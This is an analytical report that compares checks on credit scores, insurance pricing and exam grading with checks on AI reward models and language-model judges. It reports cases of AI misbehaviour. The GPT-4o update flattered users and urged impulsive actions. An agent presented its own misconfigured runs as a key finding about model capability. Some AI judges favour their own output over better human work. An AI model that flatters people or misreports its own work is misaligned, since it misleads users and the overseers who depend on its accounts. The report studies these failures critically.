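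Outcomes also arrive too late to reveal a short malfunction while it is happening. For about three weeks in March and April 2022, a coding fault at the credit bureau Equifax produced wrong scores. Lenders usually wait until a payment is 90 days late before they call a loan bad, so the fault ended before any loan made on a wrong score could have been counted as bad. By the company's count, fewer than 300,000 people had a score that was off by 25 points or more. The public learned of the fault from press reports in August. In January 2025 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau fined Equifax $15 million, partly over this fault.

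### Insurance claims and risk classes

Insurers can take much longer than lenders to find out that their forecasts were wrong. Long-term care insurance pays for a nursing home or help at home, often decades after the customer buys the policy. Many US insurers set their early prices too low because they overestimated how many customers would drop their policies and underestimated how long claimants would need care. General Electric stopped taking on this business in 2006. In 2017 it reviewed its reserves after claims came in above forecast, and in January 2018 it announced a $6.2 billion charge and a plan to put about $15 billion into its insurance business over seven years. The company found the error by comparing its forecasts with actual claims, but this came more than a decade after it stopped taking on the business, too late to change what it had sold.

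An insurer can tell from its claims whether a price is too low, but not which facts it may use to set that price. European car insurers used to charge young women less than young men, who have more serious accidents. EU law generally required equal treatment but let countries keep different prices for men and women where accurate actuarial data supported them. Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer association, challenged this exemption, and the EU's Court of Justice struck it down in March 2011. Insurers had to stop using sex to price new contracts from 21 December 2012.

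The court objected that a law meant to bring about equal treatment allowed the exemption to continue indefinitely. It did not find that the data were wrong. Both sides could have accepted every accident figure and still disagreed, so more claims data would not have helped.

The dispute was possible because the rating table listed sex as a factor. Some reward models give low scores to ordinary words for groups of people, but no such table lists these scores, so researchers had to search the models' vocabularies to find them.

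### England's exam grades in 2020

When the pandemic closed schools in 2020, the exams regulator in England, Ofqual, had to award A-level grades without exams. A-levels are the main school-leaving qualification, and university places depend on them. Teachers submitted the grade they thought each student would have got and ranked the students in each subject. For large classes, Ofqual used the ranking but replaced the teachers' grades with a distribution based on the school's past results:

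share getting a grade = C + r × (q − p)

C is the share of the school's students who got that grade in the subject in recent years. The values q and p are the shares predicted from students' earlier exam results, q for this year's students and p for those past students. The difference, q − p, adjusts for a stronger or weaker year and is multiplied by r, the share of students whose earlier results Ofqual could match.

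Suppose 20% of a school's past students got an A or better in history. Students' earlier results predict 30% for this year's group and would have predicted 22% for the past ones, and Ofqual has matched three-quarters of this year's students to their earlier results. The formula gives 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.08, or 26%. In a year group of 50, the top 13 students get an A or better. If the teachers thought 16 deserved one, the students ranked 14th to 16th get a B, however good their work was.

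Ofqual published the results on 13 August. Its formula had lowered 39.1% of the teachers' grades, mostly by one grade, and raised about 2%. Very small classes kept their teachers' grades because their schools had too few past results to use. Private schools had more of these classes, and their share of top grades rose by 4.7 percentage points, compared with 2.0 points at comprehensive schools. Students protested, and on 17 August the government gave every student the higher of the teachers' grade and the calculated one. Scotland had dropped a similar system on 11 August.

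No exam had taken place, so no student could prove that Ofqual's formula was wrong about them. They could still object to the rule, because Ofqual had published it in a report of more than 300 pages. Readers could see that the student ranked 14th got a B because of how earlier students at the same school had done, and that a student in a class of five was not graded this way. This difference in treatment is unfair even if the formula predicts well on average.

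Readers could also see weaknesses in Ofqual's evidence. Ofqual had tested the formula on the 2019 results, but teachers had not ranked the 2019 students, so the test used the order of their actual exam marks and therefore assumed a perfect ranking. A neural network trained on the same records might have lowered many of the same grades, and students would have had much less basis for challenging them. However, Ofqual had consulted on its general approach in the spring but published the full technical report only on results day, so outside critics had little chance to prevent the damage.

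The reversal removed an unfair rule but did not make the grades accurate. The share of A and A* grades rose from about 25% in 2019 to about 38%, and students are very unlikely to have improved that much in a year. A successful appeal shows that people would not accept a score, which is weaker evidence of error than a default.

### Essay scoring in state tests

People can at least check a machine-scored essay by reading it again. Massachusetts uses an automated scorer in its state tests. In 2025 an elementary school teacher in Lowell noticed that some students' scores didn't match their essays. A district official re-marked three of them and found that two were off by one or two points and the third, which had received 0 out of 7, deserved a 6, according to Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025). The rubric in the state education department's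 guide to the tests, *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System*, gives younger students up to four points for ideas and three for the conventions of English. A six-point gap on that scale looks like a malfunction rather than a difference of opinion.

The teacher raised the problem in mid-July, during the period when districts can report errors in preliminary results. The state's contractor, Cognia, investigated and rescored the affected essays, and the state considered the matter resolved in early August. About 1,400 of 750,000 essays, roughly one in 540, had wrong scores. The state said one or two students were affected in each of 145 districts, but 1,400 essays would average nearly ten per district.

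People also score 10% of the essays to check the machine's scores. If the state chose these at random, they should have included about 140 of the misscored essays. Yet the state learned of the fault from the reporting period. The checkers may have missed the pattern because 140 wrong scores among 75,000 can look like ordinary disagreement between scorers. The teacher saw far fewer essays but knew what the students could do.

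Texas has had a longer dispute over its automated scorer, which it introduced in December 2023. After the first round of computer-graded exams, critics pointed to a jump in the number of students who got zero for their writing. State officials had other explanations, including that many of the students were retaking the exam. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* found that the engine's scoring met the agency's performance criteria for every question on a random sample of responses. The engine sends responses to people when its confidence is low, and the study found that it scored those responses badly. Sending them to people is a useful safeguard, but it can't catch errors that the engine makes with high confidence.

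Schools can ask for a person to rescore an answer. Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026) gives figures that the Texas Tribune obtained from the state. Requests for the reading tests rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. More than 13,300 of the 2026 requests, about 21%, led to higher scores. That was twice as many as the year before, so the success rate in 2025 must have been about 31%. The rate probably fell because schools challenge the most suspicious scores first, and a smaller share of the remaining scores are wrong.

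*STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026) reports that the automated scoring engine had initially graded 58% of the answers whose results improved, and people 42%. People manually review only about a quarter of all scores, so if that quarter is what counts as graded by people, their scores were overrepresented among the corrections. This doesn't prove that people grade less accurately, because they get the answers that are difficult for the engine to score, and schools didn't pick their requests at random. But it does mean that a rescoring count can't be treated as the engine's error rate.

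Scoring affects schools as well as individual students. In *11 Texas districts, campuses to see A-F ratings increase*, Menchaca (2026) reports that the state raised the accountability ratings of some districts and campuses after a manual rescoring. State officials called the changes part of an annual accuracy review, but correction still depends on a school having the time and motive to look for errors.

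### The flattering ChatGPT update

The best-documented failure of reward signals in a deployed AI system began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to the company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

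OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and how much users like the response. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

| Response to a user's bad business plan | Primary signal | Thumbs signal | Total with weights 80% and 20% | Total with weights 50% and 50% |
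|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the main flaw | 8 | 5 | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Praises the plan | 6 | 9 | 6.6 | 7.5 |

Each signal still scores the two responses the same way, but with the second set of weights, training favors praise. OpenAI does not give the real weights. It calls its explanation an early assessment and lists other possible contributors, including fresher data and ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. The thumbs signal is a plausible main cause, but the company has not published an experiment that isolates its effect. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, was interested to learn that this was the first time OpenAI had added such a reward. He considered any use of thumbs-up data risky.

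The update generally did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations before release, but none of the evaluations that could affect a launch measured flattery. The small share of users who received the update in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, though their concerns were mostly about tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the evaluation and A/B test results than to the testers' impressions, and released the update.

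The A/B test had much the same weakness as the reward because both measured what users liked in the short term. A model trained to please users would be expected to do well. The test results also weaken the defense that raters' preferences are the outcome of interest. By that standard the update was an improvement, but OpenAI withdrew it because the model's behavior conflicted with the company's written principles and with what many users said after using it for some time.

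Users soon complained, according to the newsletter article *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. By Sunday 27 April, it was clear to OpenAI that the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It later promised to add tests for flattery, try some updates on volunteers first, and block a launch over bad behavior even if the A/B tests look good.

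The last promise gives expert impressions more power to overrule a number, which Dawes, Faust and Meehl warned against. The testers were right this time, but OpenAI hasn't reported how often they have had a similar feeling about an update that turned out to be fine. Without that figure, one success doesn't show that their impressions are a good guide. Still, blocking a good update does much less harm than releasing a harmful one to hundreds of millions of people, so the policy could make sense even if the testers are often wrong.

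### Models that prefer their own work

Epoch AI, a research group, tests AI models on tasks from its own work, such as planning research projects and designing charts. People grade the results by the standard they apply to staff. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models met that standard on any task, and that the models preferred their own output to better work by people.

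In one task from an earlier round of the tests, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A judge that misread the failures in the same way would give the report a good mark.

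Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, which found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could make it worse. Human examiners may also favor their own work, but they rarely grade it. An AI developer may use one model both to write responses and to judge them, or use a judge from the same family. If that judge scores familiar work above a better human example, training will move the model away from the human example.

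Epoch could detect the preference because its staff knew the work and graded it by hand. Hong and colleagues note that this takes more effort than most benchmarks require. It also can't scale to the millions of responses in a training run.

### Which errors come to light

The cases differ more in how people found the error than in how large it was.

| System | Who noticed | What exposed the error | How long it took |
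|---|---|---|---|
| Subprime default models | Lenders and investors | Defaults | Years |
| Long-term care insurance | The insurer | Claims above forecast | Decades for some policies |
| England's exam grades | Students | Lowered grades and a published rule | Hours |
| Massachusetts essay scorer | A teacher | Rereading the essays | Weeks |
| GPT-4o update | Users and OpenAI staff | Conversations with the model | About three days |

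These are failures that somebody noticed and made public, so they are a biased sample. Suppose one system makes 100 serious errors and people discover half of them, while another makes 1,000 and people discover 2%. The first will have 50 known errors and the second only 20, though the second made ten times as many. Texas has thousands of known scoring errors partly because schools there can ask for essays to be rescored. New Jersey scored about 90% of its essays by machine alone in the year before its 2026 tests, according to the education newsletter ClassCloud. Fewer known errors there would not show that its scorer is better than Texas's. For the same reason, the short list of public incidents involving reward models is weak evidence that they work well.

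In credit and insurance, outcomes eventually expose many errors, even if nobody complains. In grading, an affected person can complain, subject to the appeal rights covered in the next section. A reward model usually has neither safeguard. If ChatGPT gives bad advice about repairing a boiler and it leaks, the developer gets no record of the leak. The user might press thumbs-down, but many users will have pressed thumbs-up before trying the repair.

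Users also can't appeal against a score they never see. Carla knows the lender turned her down and can ask why, but a ChatGPT user sees one response and doesn't know which alternatives training made less likely. The flattery in the GPT-4o update was unusually easy to catch because anyone could recognize it and it affected a very large number of people at once. A reward model that slightly favors confident mistakes about drug doses would be harder to catch, since most people who receive the answers don't know the right dose.

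The selective labels problem applies to responses as well as applicants, because users give feedback only on the responses they get from the trained model. If the reward model wrongly gives low scores to a good kind of answer, the trained model stops writing it and users can't rate it. The developer may then never learn of the error, just as a bank that never lends to anyone with 85 points can't learn whether those applicants would repay.

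Testing rejected cases costs the developer much less than it costs the bank. A bank has to risk $5,000 on a borrower, while a developer can save a random sample of low-scoring responses and pay experts to check them without showing them to any user. Except on tasks such as code or arithmetic, the experts usually provide another opinion rather than an outcome. That opinion is still useful if the expert has time to look up the facts and doesn't know the response's score.

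## Legal and professional standards for scoring systems

No rule requires an AI developer to have experts check the responses that its reward model scored low. Lenders, insurers and testing companies have written rules for checking their scores, some binding and some advisory. These rules show which checks people in those fields came to consider necessary, so they are a useful test for learned evaluators. Several of the US rules changed in 2026, and some that people still cite no longer exist.

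### The four-part test in US credit law

Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, gives a four-part definition of an "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" credit scoring system.

1. The data come from a comparison of creditworthy and non-creditworthy people who applied within a reasonable period beforehand.
2. The system's purpose is to evaluate creditworthiness in the legitimate business interests of the lender that uses it.
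3. Its builders developed and validated it by accepted statistical methods.
4. The lender revalidates it periodically and adjusts it as needed to keep its predictions accurate.

Lenders can use scorecards that fail this test. According to the official commentary in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the definition only sets the conditions for using age as a predictive factor. Any system that doesn't meet it counts as "judgmental", however mechanical it is, and can consider age only in narrower ways. Even a qualifying system can't take points off an applicant for being elderly. Qualifying therefore gives lenders little extra freedom, but regulators drew the line roughly where Dawes, Faust and Meehl did, by requiring data on how earlier cases turned out.

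An ordinary reward model would fail the first part because its developers compare responses that raters preferred with responses that raters rejected. This is like a bank building its scorecard from its loan officers' approvals. The second and third parts are easier to meet.

The fourth depends on how the developer revalidates. The CFPB's commentary suggests two methods. A lender can look at the delinquency rate in each band of scores, which requires outcomes, or it can check whether recent applicants still resemble the ones it used for validation, which requires only their data. For the second check, lenders often use a population stability index:

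index = sum over score bands of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

By a common rule of thumb in lending, a population stability index above 0.25 indicates a major shift in the distribution of scores. Suppose a developer validated a reward model on responses of which 30% scored low, 50% middling and 20% high, and after training the shares are 5%, 25% and 70%. The index is 1.25, five times that threshold. But training is meant to move responses into the high band, so a successful run could easily exceed 0.25 too. The index can't show whether the responses improved or the trained model found the reward model's mistakes.

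A lender that saw such a shift would check its scorecard against new borrowers. The nearest equivalent for a reward model is to collect new labels during training. In its 2023 report on the Llama 2 models, Meta wrote that it collected new human comparisons every week, using responses from recent versions of the model, and updated its reward models with them.

The commentary also makes each lender responsible for validating a system on its own data once it has some, even if the system was developed on data pooled from many lenders. By that standard, a developer who downloads a reward model has to test it on the prompts and responses it will be used on, instead of relying on its benchmark score.

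### Reasons for refusal and the end of the effects test

Under Regulation B, a lender that rejects an applicant must give the specific, principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The reasons must relate to factors the system actually scored. An AI judge's written explanation wouldn't meet this standard by itself, because in earlier experiments such explanations often omitted labels that had changed the verdict.

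The CFPB's amendments of April 2026 kept the duty to give reasons but removed the "effects test", which let applicants challenge a neutral rule because of its results. Suppose a lender gives 20 points for five years at the same address, and members of one ethnic group move more often for reasons unrelated to repayment. Under the old rule, members of that group could challenge those points even if the lender hadn't meant to exclude anyone, and the lender would have needed a legitimate business justification. Under Regulation B, a neutral factor now counts as discrimination only if the lender designed or applied it as a proxy, intending to advantage or disadvantage a protected group.

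The change took effect on 21 July 2026, according to the GAO's report to Congress, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued on 29 October to overturn it. This is the second such case, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. Mortgage lenders face a separate risk because the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that people can bring claims based on discriminatory effects under the Fair Housing Act.

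A test of intention would be nearly useless for a reward model. Some of these models give low scores to ordinary words for groups of people, probably without anyone intending it, and the only way to detect this is to compare the scores.

### Bank guidance on model risk

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, issued SR 11-7 in April 2011. It was the main US document on checking banks' models until the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it on 17 April 2026. On the same day, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew that agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

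The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* is advisory. Regulators won't criticize a bank merely for not following it, but they can still act against unlawful or unsafe practices. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative and agentic AI, so it doesn't cover language-model judges. It arguably does cover a bank's reward model, because a reward model generates no text and the guidance covers other AI models that turn data into quantitative estimates. This distinction is odd because developers use judges and reward models for much the same jobs.

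The principles are still a good guide to what can go wrong. One is outcomes analysis, which compares a model's output with what happened in the world. The Federal Reserve adds that when a model's design relies heavily on expert judgment, this comparison helps to evaluate that judgment, as survival times did for Einhorn's pathologists. A developer who has only raters' labels can't make this comparison.

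Banks should also do additional analysis before they extend a model to a new use. AI developers routinely test a judge on a fixed set of responses and then train against the judge. Training against the judge is a new use, and the experiments by Liu and colleagues showed that the fixed test can reveal little about it.

The guidance also covers the risk that arises when several models share data, assumptions or methods. A developer who trains against one judge and evaluates the trained model with a similar one faces this risk, because both judges may overrate the same responses.

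The last principle is "effective challenge", meaning criticism by people with the expertise to find faults, the independence to be objective and the standing to get things changed. Despite its expert testers' doubts, OpenAI released the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users. Under bank guidance, the critics' standing is part of the check, so by that measure OpenAI's process was incomplete even though the testers did their job.

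In November 2026 the OCC partly filled the gap for generative AI by announcing a framework for its examiners in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title uses the government's new term for AI, which comes from a recent executive order, and the framework covers AI in general. The OCC suggests basing a system's risk class on the consequences of failure and how much freedom the system has, not on how sophisticated it is. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. On this view, a small reward model that shapes a chatbot with millions of users deserves more scrutiny than a large one in a research project.

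Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, points out that the framework sets no enforceable requirements. Most of its advice describes what a bank "may" do, such as naming an accountable owner for each use or monitoring for rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. Monitoring average performance alone would miss errors that are rare at first but become common through training. But because these measures are optional, US banking is now a weaker example of legally required model validation than people who cite it may think.

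### Actuarial standards and insurance supervisors

American actuaries work under standards of practice that bind the individual actuary rather than the insurer. The Actuarial Standards Board's 2005 standard on risk classification called for characteristics related to expected outcomes, such as the cost of claims. The actuary didn't have to prove that a characteristic caused the claims, but the characteristic had to be objective, which meant it was based on observable facts that people could readily verify and not easily manipulate. For example, the standard didn't count "blindness" as objective, but it did count vision corrected to no better than 20/100.

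Many rubric criteria fail this test in the same way as "blindness". For example, "avoids jargon" requires judgment, and a factual version would be "contains no word from this list". But that version would be easier to game as well as easier to verify, because greater precision doesn't prevent manipulation. A driver can't easily change their age or accident record, whereas a model in training can change every word of its response. An actuary applying the standard strictly would reject almost everything a reward model looks at, and would want facts from outside the text, such as whether a cited source exists.

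The checks suggested in the board's 2019 standard on modeling include comparing a model's output with historical results and testing the model on data not used to build it. Under the standard, an actuary who relies on someone else's model should make a reasonable attempt to understand its purpose, general operation, main sensitivities and limitations, and should disclose the reliance. A developer who uses another company's language model as a judge could do most of this but would have trouble identifying its main sensitivities, which outside researchers have had to discover by experiment.

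These standards also give actuaries a personal stake in their work, because an actuary who signs off on a bad rate can face professional discipline. People who build reward models have no comparable disciplinary body, and no agreed standard for one to enforce.

Insurance regulators have added rules for AI. In December 2023, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, whose members are the US state regulators, adopted a model bulletin that calls for insurers to have a written program governing their AI systems, including those they buy. Many states have since issued their own versions. Colorado goes further, with a 2021 law against unfair discrimination through insurers' algorithms and outside consumer data. Unlike the new Regulation B, the law covers discriminatory results as well as intent.

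### Thresholds for essay scorers

Grading has the most specific standards and is also the closest precedent. In *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (2012), David Williamson, Xiaoming Xi and Jay Breyer of ETS set out the thresholds that the company used to decide whether a machine could mark essays. Their main measure is quadratic weighted kappa, a version of kappa that punishes large disagreements more than small ones:

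weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared gap between paired marks / average squared gap expected by chance)

A gap of two points therefore counts four times as much as a gap of one. The framework flags a scorer that misses any of these limits.

| Check | Limit |
|---|---|
| Agreement between machine and examiner | at least 0.70 |
| Loss compared with agreement between two examiners | at most 0.10 |
| Difference in average mark, all students | at most 0.15 standard deviations |
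| Difference in average mark, any subgroup | at most 0.10 standard deviations |

The threshold of 0.70 is based on the square of the correlation, which is the share of the variation in the examiners' marks that the machine's marks account for. At 0.70 that share is about half, and at lower correlations most of the variation is unexplained.

Suppose two examiners' marks agree with each other at 0.85, and the machine's marks agree with an examiner's at 0.73. The machine passes the first check but fails the second, because its agreement is 0.12 lower than theirs. Suppose its marks also average 0.05 standard deviations above the examiners' across all students, but 0.12 below them for students whose first language isn't English. It passes the third check but fails the fourth.

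The two agreement limits work best together, as results for the AI judges that Yang and colleagues tested show. On PandaLM, the best judge had a kappa of 0.753, compared with 0.920 between people, so it would meet the minimum but fail the limit on loss relative to human agreement. On the technical questions, the figures were 0.620 and 0.562, so that judge would fail the minimum but meet the limit on loss. These comparisons are rough because the limits are for weighted kappa. Without the minimum, a judge could pass just because the raters agree so little with each other.

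The limits on average marks also catch a judge that is consistently too harsh or too lenient, which a correlation can't show. Developers who have human marks could run this check on their judges today. The check makes less sense for a reward model, because its average score is arbitrary. Developers could still check whether the reward model favors responses written for one group over equally good ones written for another.

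Passing every check shows only that a scorer marks a fixed set of essays much as examiners do. Williamson, Xi and Breyer knew this and also wanted its scores compared with independent measures, such as other test scores. They set their thresholds for students who write one essay each, not for a system that can submit thousands and learn from every mark.

The 2014 *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by three American professional bodies, states that developers of an automated scorer should document what responses at each score level look like and give the theoretical and empirical grounds for the algorithm. Developers of an essay scorer can collect typical essays that earned a 4, but a reward model's score of 2.0 has no fixed meaning from one prompt to another, so its developers can't collect typical responses for that score.

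Grading has a stronger tradition of appeal than lending. Texas schools can have a person rescore an essay, and England's exam boards normally review marking on request. The rules in England in 2020 were an exception, giving students little room to challenge how a formula graded them. US borrowers can dispute a wrong fact in their credit file, but Regulation B gives them no right to have another person reconsider the lender's decision.

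### Europe's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates AI systems largely by how they are used. Its list of high-risk uses includes evaluating people's creditworthiness, except to detect fraud, and assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance, but not in car or home insurance. In education, the list covers admissions, evaluating what students have learned, deciding what level of education someone should get, and detecting cheating in tests.

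Providers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, document the system, test its accuracy and make human oversight possible. People affected by a decision will be able to ask for an explanation of the system's role in it. These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed here. EU data protection law already lets people contest some fully automated decisions and ask for human review. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that these rights can apply to a credit score itself if the lender relies heavily on it.

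A language model that marks school exams would therefore be a high-risk system. The same model would generally not be one if a developer used it only to score a chatbot's answers during training, because scoring a chatbot is not on the list and the Act exempts most development work before a product reaches the market.

The EU AI Act applies to reward models indirectly. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation for regulators that covers their training methods, their main design choices and what the model is designed to optimize for. A developer probably couldn't explain that last item properly without describing the reward model. But the developer doesn't have to publish the explanation, and the Act sets no minimum accuracy for the reward model. The documentation for a credit-scoring system built with the help of a reward model must also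 cover design choices.

### Documentation cards for AI judges

*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a professional standard written for learned evaluators. It proposes that anyone who uses a language-model judge fill in five cards with 45 questions in all. The cards follow earlier templates for documenting data sets and AI models.

| Card | Questions | Example |
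|---|---|---|
| Context | 9 | Who is the intended audience of the evaluation? |
| Evaluation criteria | 9 | What do the criteria miss? |
| Prototyping | 9 | Did the test set include hard cases? |
| Pipeline | 10 | Which version of the model, and when did the user access it? |
| Evaluation | 8 | What harms could arise from incorrect results? |

The cards draw on a distinction from political science between a concept, the indicators that represent it and the resulting scores. A developer measuring the quality of summaries first has to define a good summary, then choose criteria, and only then have the judge produce scores. Chehbouni and colleagues also want users to consider both the judge's correlation with a reference measure and what happens when people act on the scores.

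Some of the questions would have helped in cases described earlier. A developer who had to write down what the criteria miss might have noticed that the medical rubrics in the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues rarely penalized false or irrelevant additions. The pipeline card records the exact model and version, so readers could at least see that two results came from different judges, though not whether the newer judge measures the same thing.

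The cards have no pass mark, whereas a scorer can fail ETS's much cruder limits. A developer could answer all 45 questions honestly, show that the judge is poor, and still use it without breaking any rule. The questions cover whether the judge is for training or evaluation, but not how its accuracy changes as the trained model adapts to it. They also omit later outcomes, appeals and who is responsible if the judge fails.

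### The duties side by side

This table compares the main duties in credit, insurance and grading with current AI practice. The last column covers only what developers have made public, and some may do more internally.

| Duty | Could a reward model or judge meet it? | Does any developer report doing so? |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome data | Only where something other than opinion can settle the answer | Yes for code and mathematics, mostly with programs as the checkers; rarely for advice |
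| Validation on fresh cases | Yes, but usually against labels | Yes, including Meta for Llama 2 |
| Revalidation | Yes, with new labels as responses change | Yes, Meta for Llama 2 |
| Reasons | A judge can write some, but someone must test them; a reward model needs a special design | Mostly research prototypes |
| Subgroup tests | Yes, by comparing scores across groups of users or topics | Mostly outside researchers |
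| Appeal | Not by users, who never see the score; experts could review a sample of low scores | No well-known example |
| Named responsible person | Yes, at almost no cost | No well-known example for a reward model |

Technical limits explain only some of the gaps. Data on the outcomes of open-ended advice are hard to get, and nobody yet knows how to extract reliable reasons from an ordinary reward model. But developers could easily name a responsible person and publish the results of a subgroup test. They have adopted the checks that help them build a better model, such as validation and new labels, and have done less to adopt those that would mainly help outsiders hold them to account.

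### Scoring people and scoring text

A developer could object that most of this is irrelevant to reward models. Lenders owe Carla reasons because they turned her down, and a student can appeal because the grade is theirs. A reward model scores text, which has no interests. Nobody loses a loan or a university place when it gives a paragraph a low score, so there would be no one to use a right of appeal.

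This is a good objection to requiring appeals and individual reasons, at least in the form lenders and examiners know. It doesn't apply to requiring outcome data, validation or revalidation. Bank supervisors want those checks because a bad model can ruin a bank, and would want them even if borrowers had no rights. Naming a responsible person also makes sense whatever the model scores.

A reward model also affects people, because it helps shape what every user of the trained model reads. Unlike the applicants affected by a lender's scorecard, these users haven't applied for anything and may not know that a score is involved. If a reward model undervalues answers that mention gay people, a gay user asking about health may get worse advice without being refused. Subgroup tests are therefore still necessary, but the groups consist of people who use the trained model or appear in its answers.

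The duty to give reasons would also take a different form. Users gain little from knowing the reasons behind one paragraph's score, but researchers and regulators could use a published account of what the evaluator rewards, including results from tests of how changes to the text affect its score. This account would be more like the safety file for a medicine than the letter Carla gets from the lender.

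Checking the evaluator as well as the finished model is worth the effort until tests of finished models are more independent of the evaluators that trained them. A developer could also object that users interact with the trained model, not the reward model, so the evaluator's quality may not matter much if the finished model behaves well in tests. Testing the finished model is essential and can catch faults from any source. But developers often use another AI judge for those tests, which may share the evaluator's mistakes, and OpenAI's tests before the GPT-4o update did not stop the flattery.

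The objection fails when the text being scored is a person's own work. Companies already use language models to mark students' answers, and a bank could use one to read the letter that came with Ana's application. In both cases the score affects a person, and the examiner or lender still owes that person whatever reasons, reviews and fair treatment the law required before the software changed.
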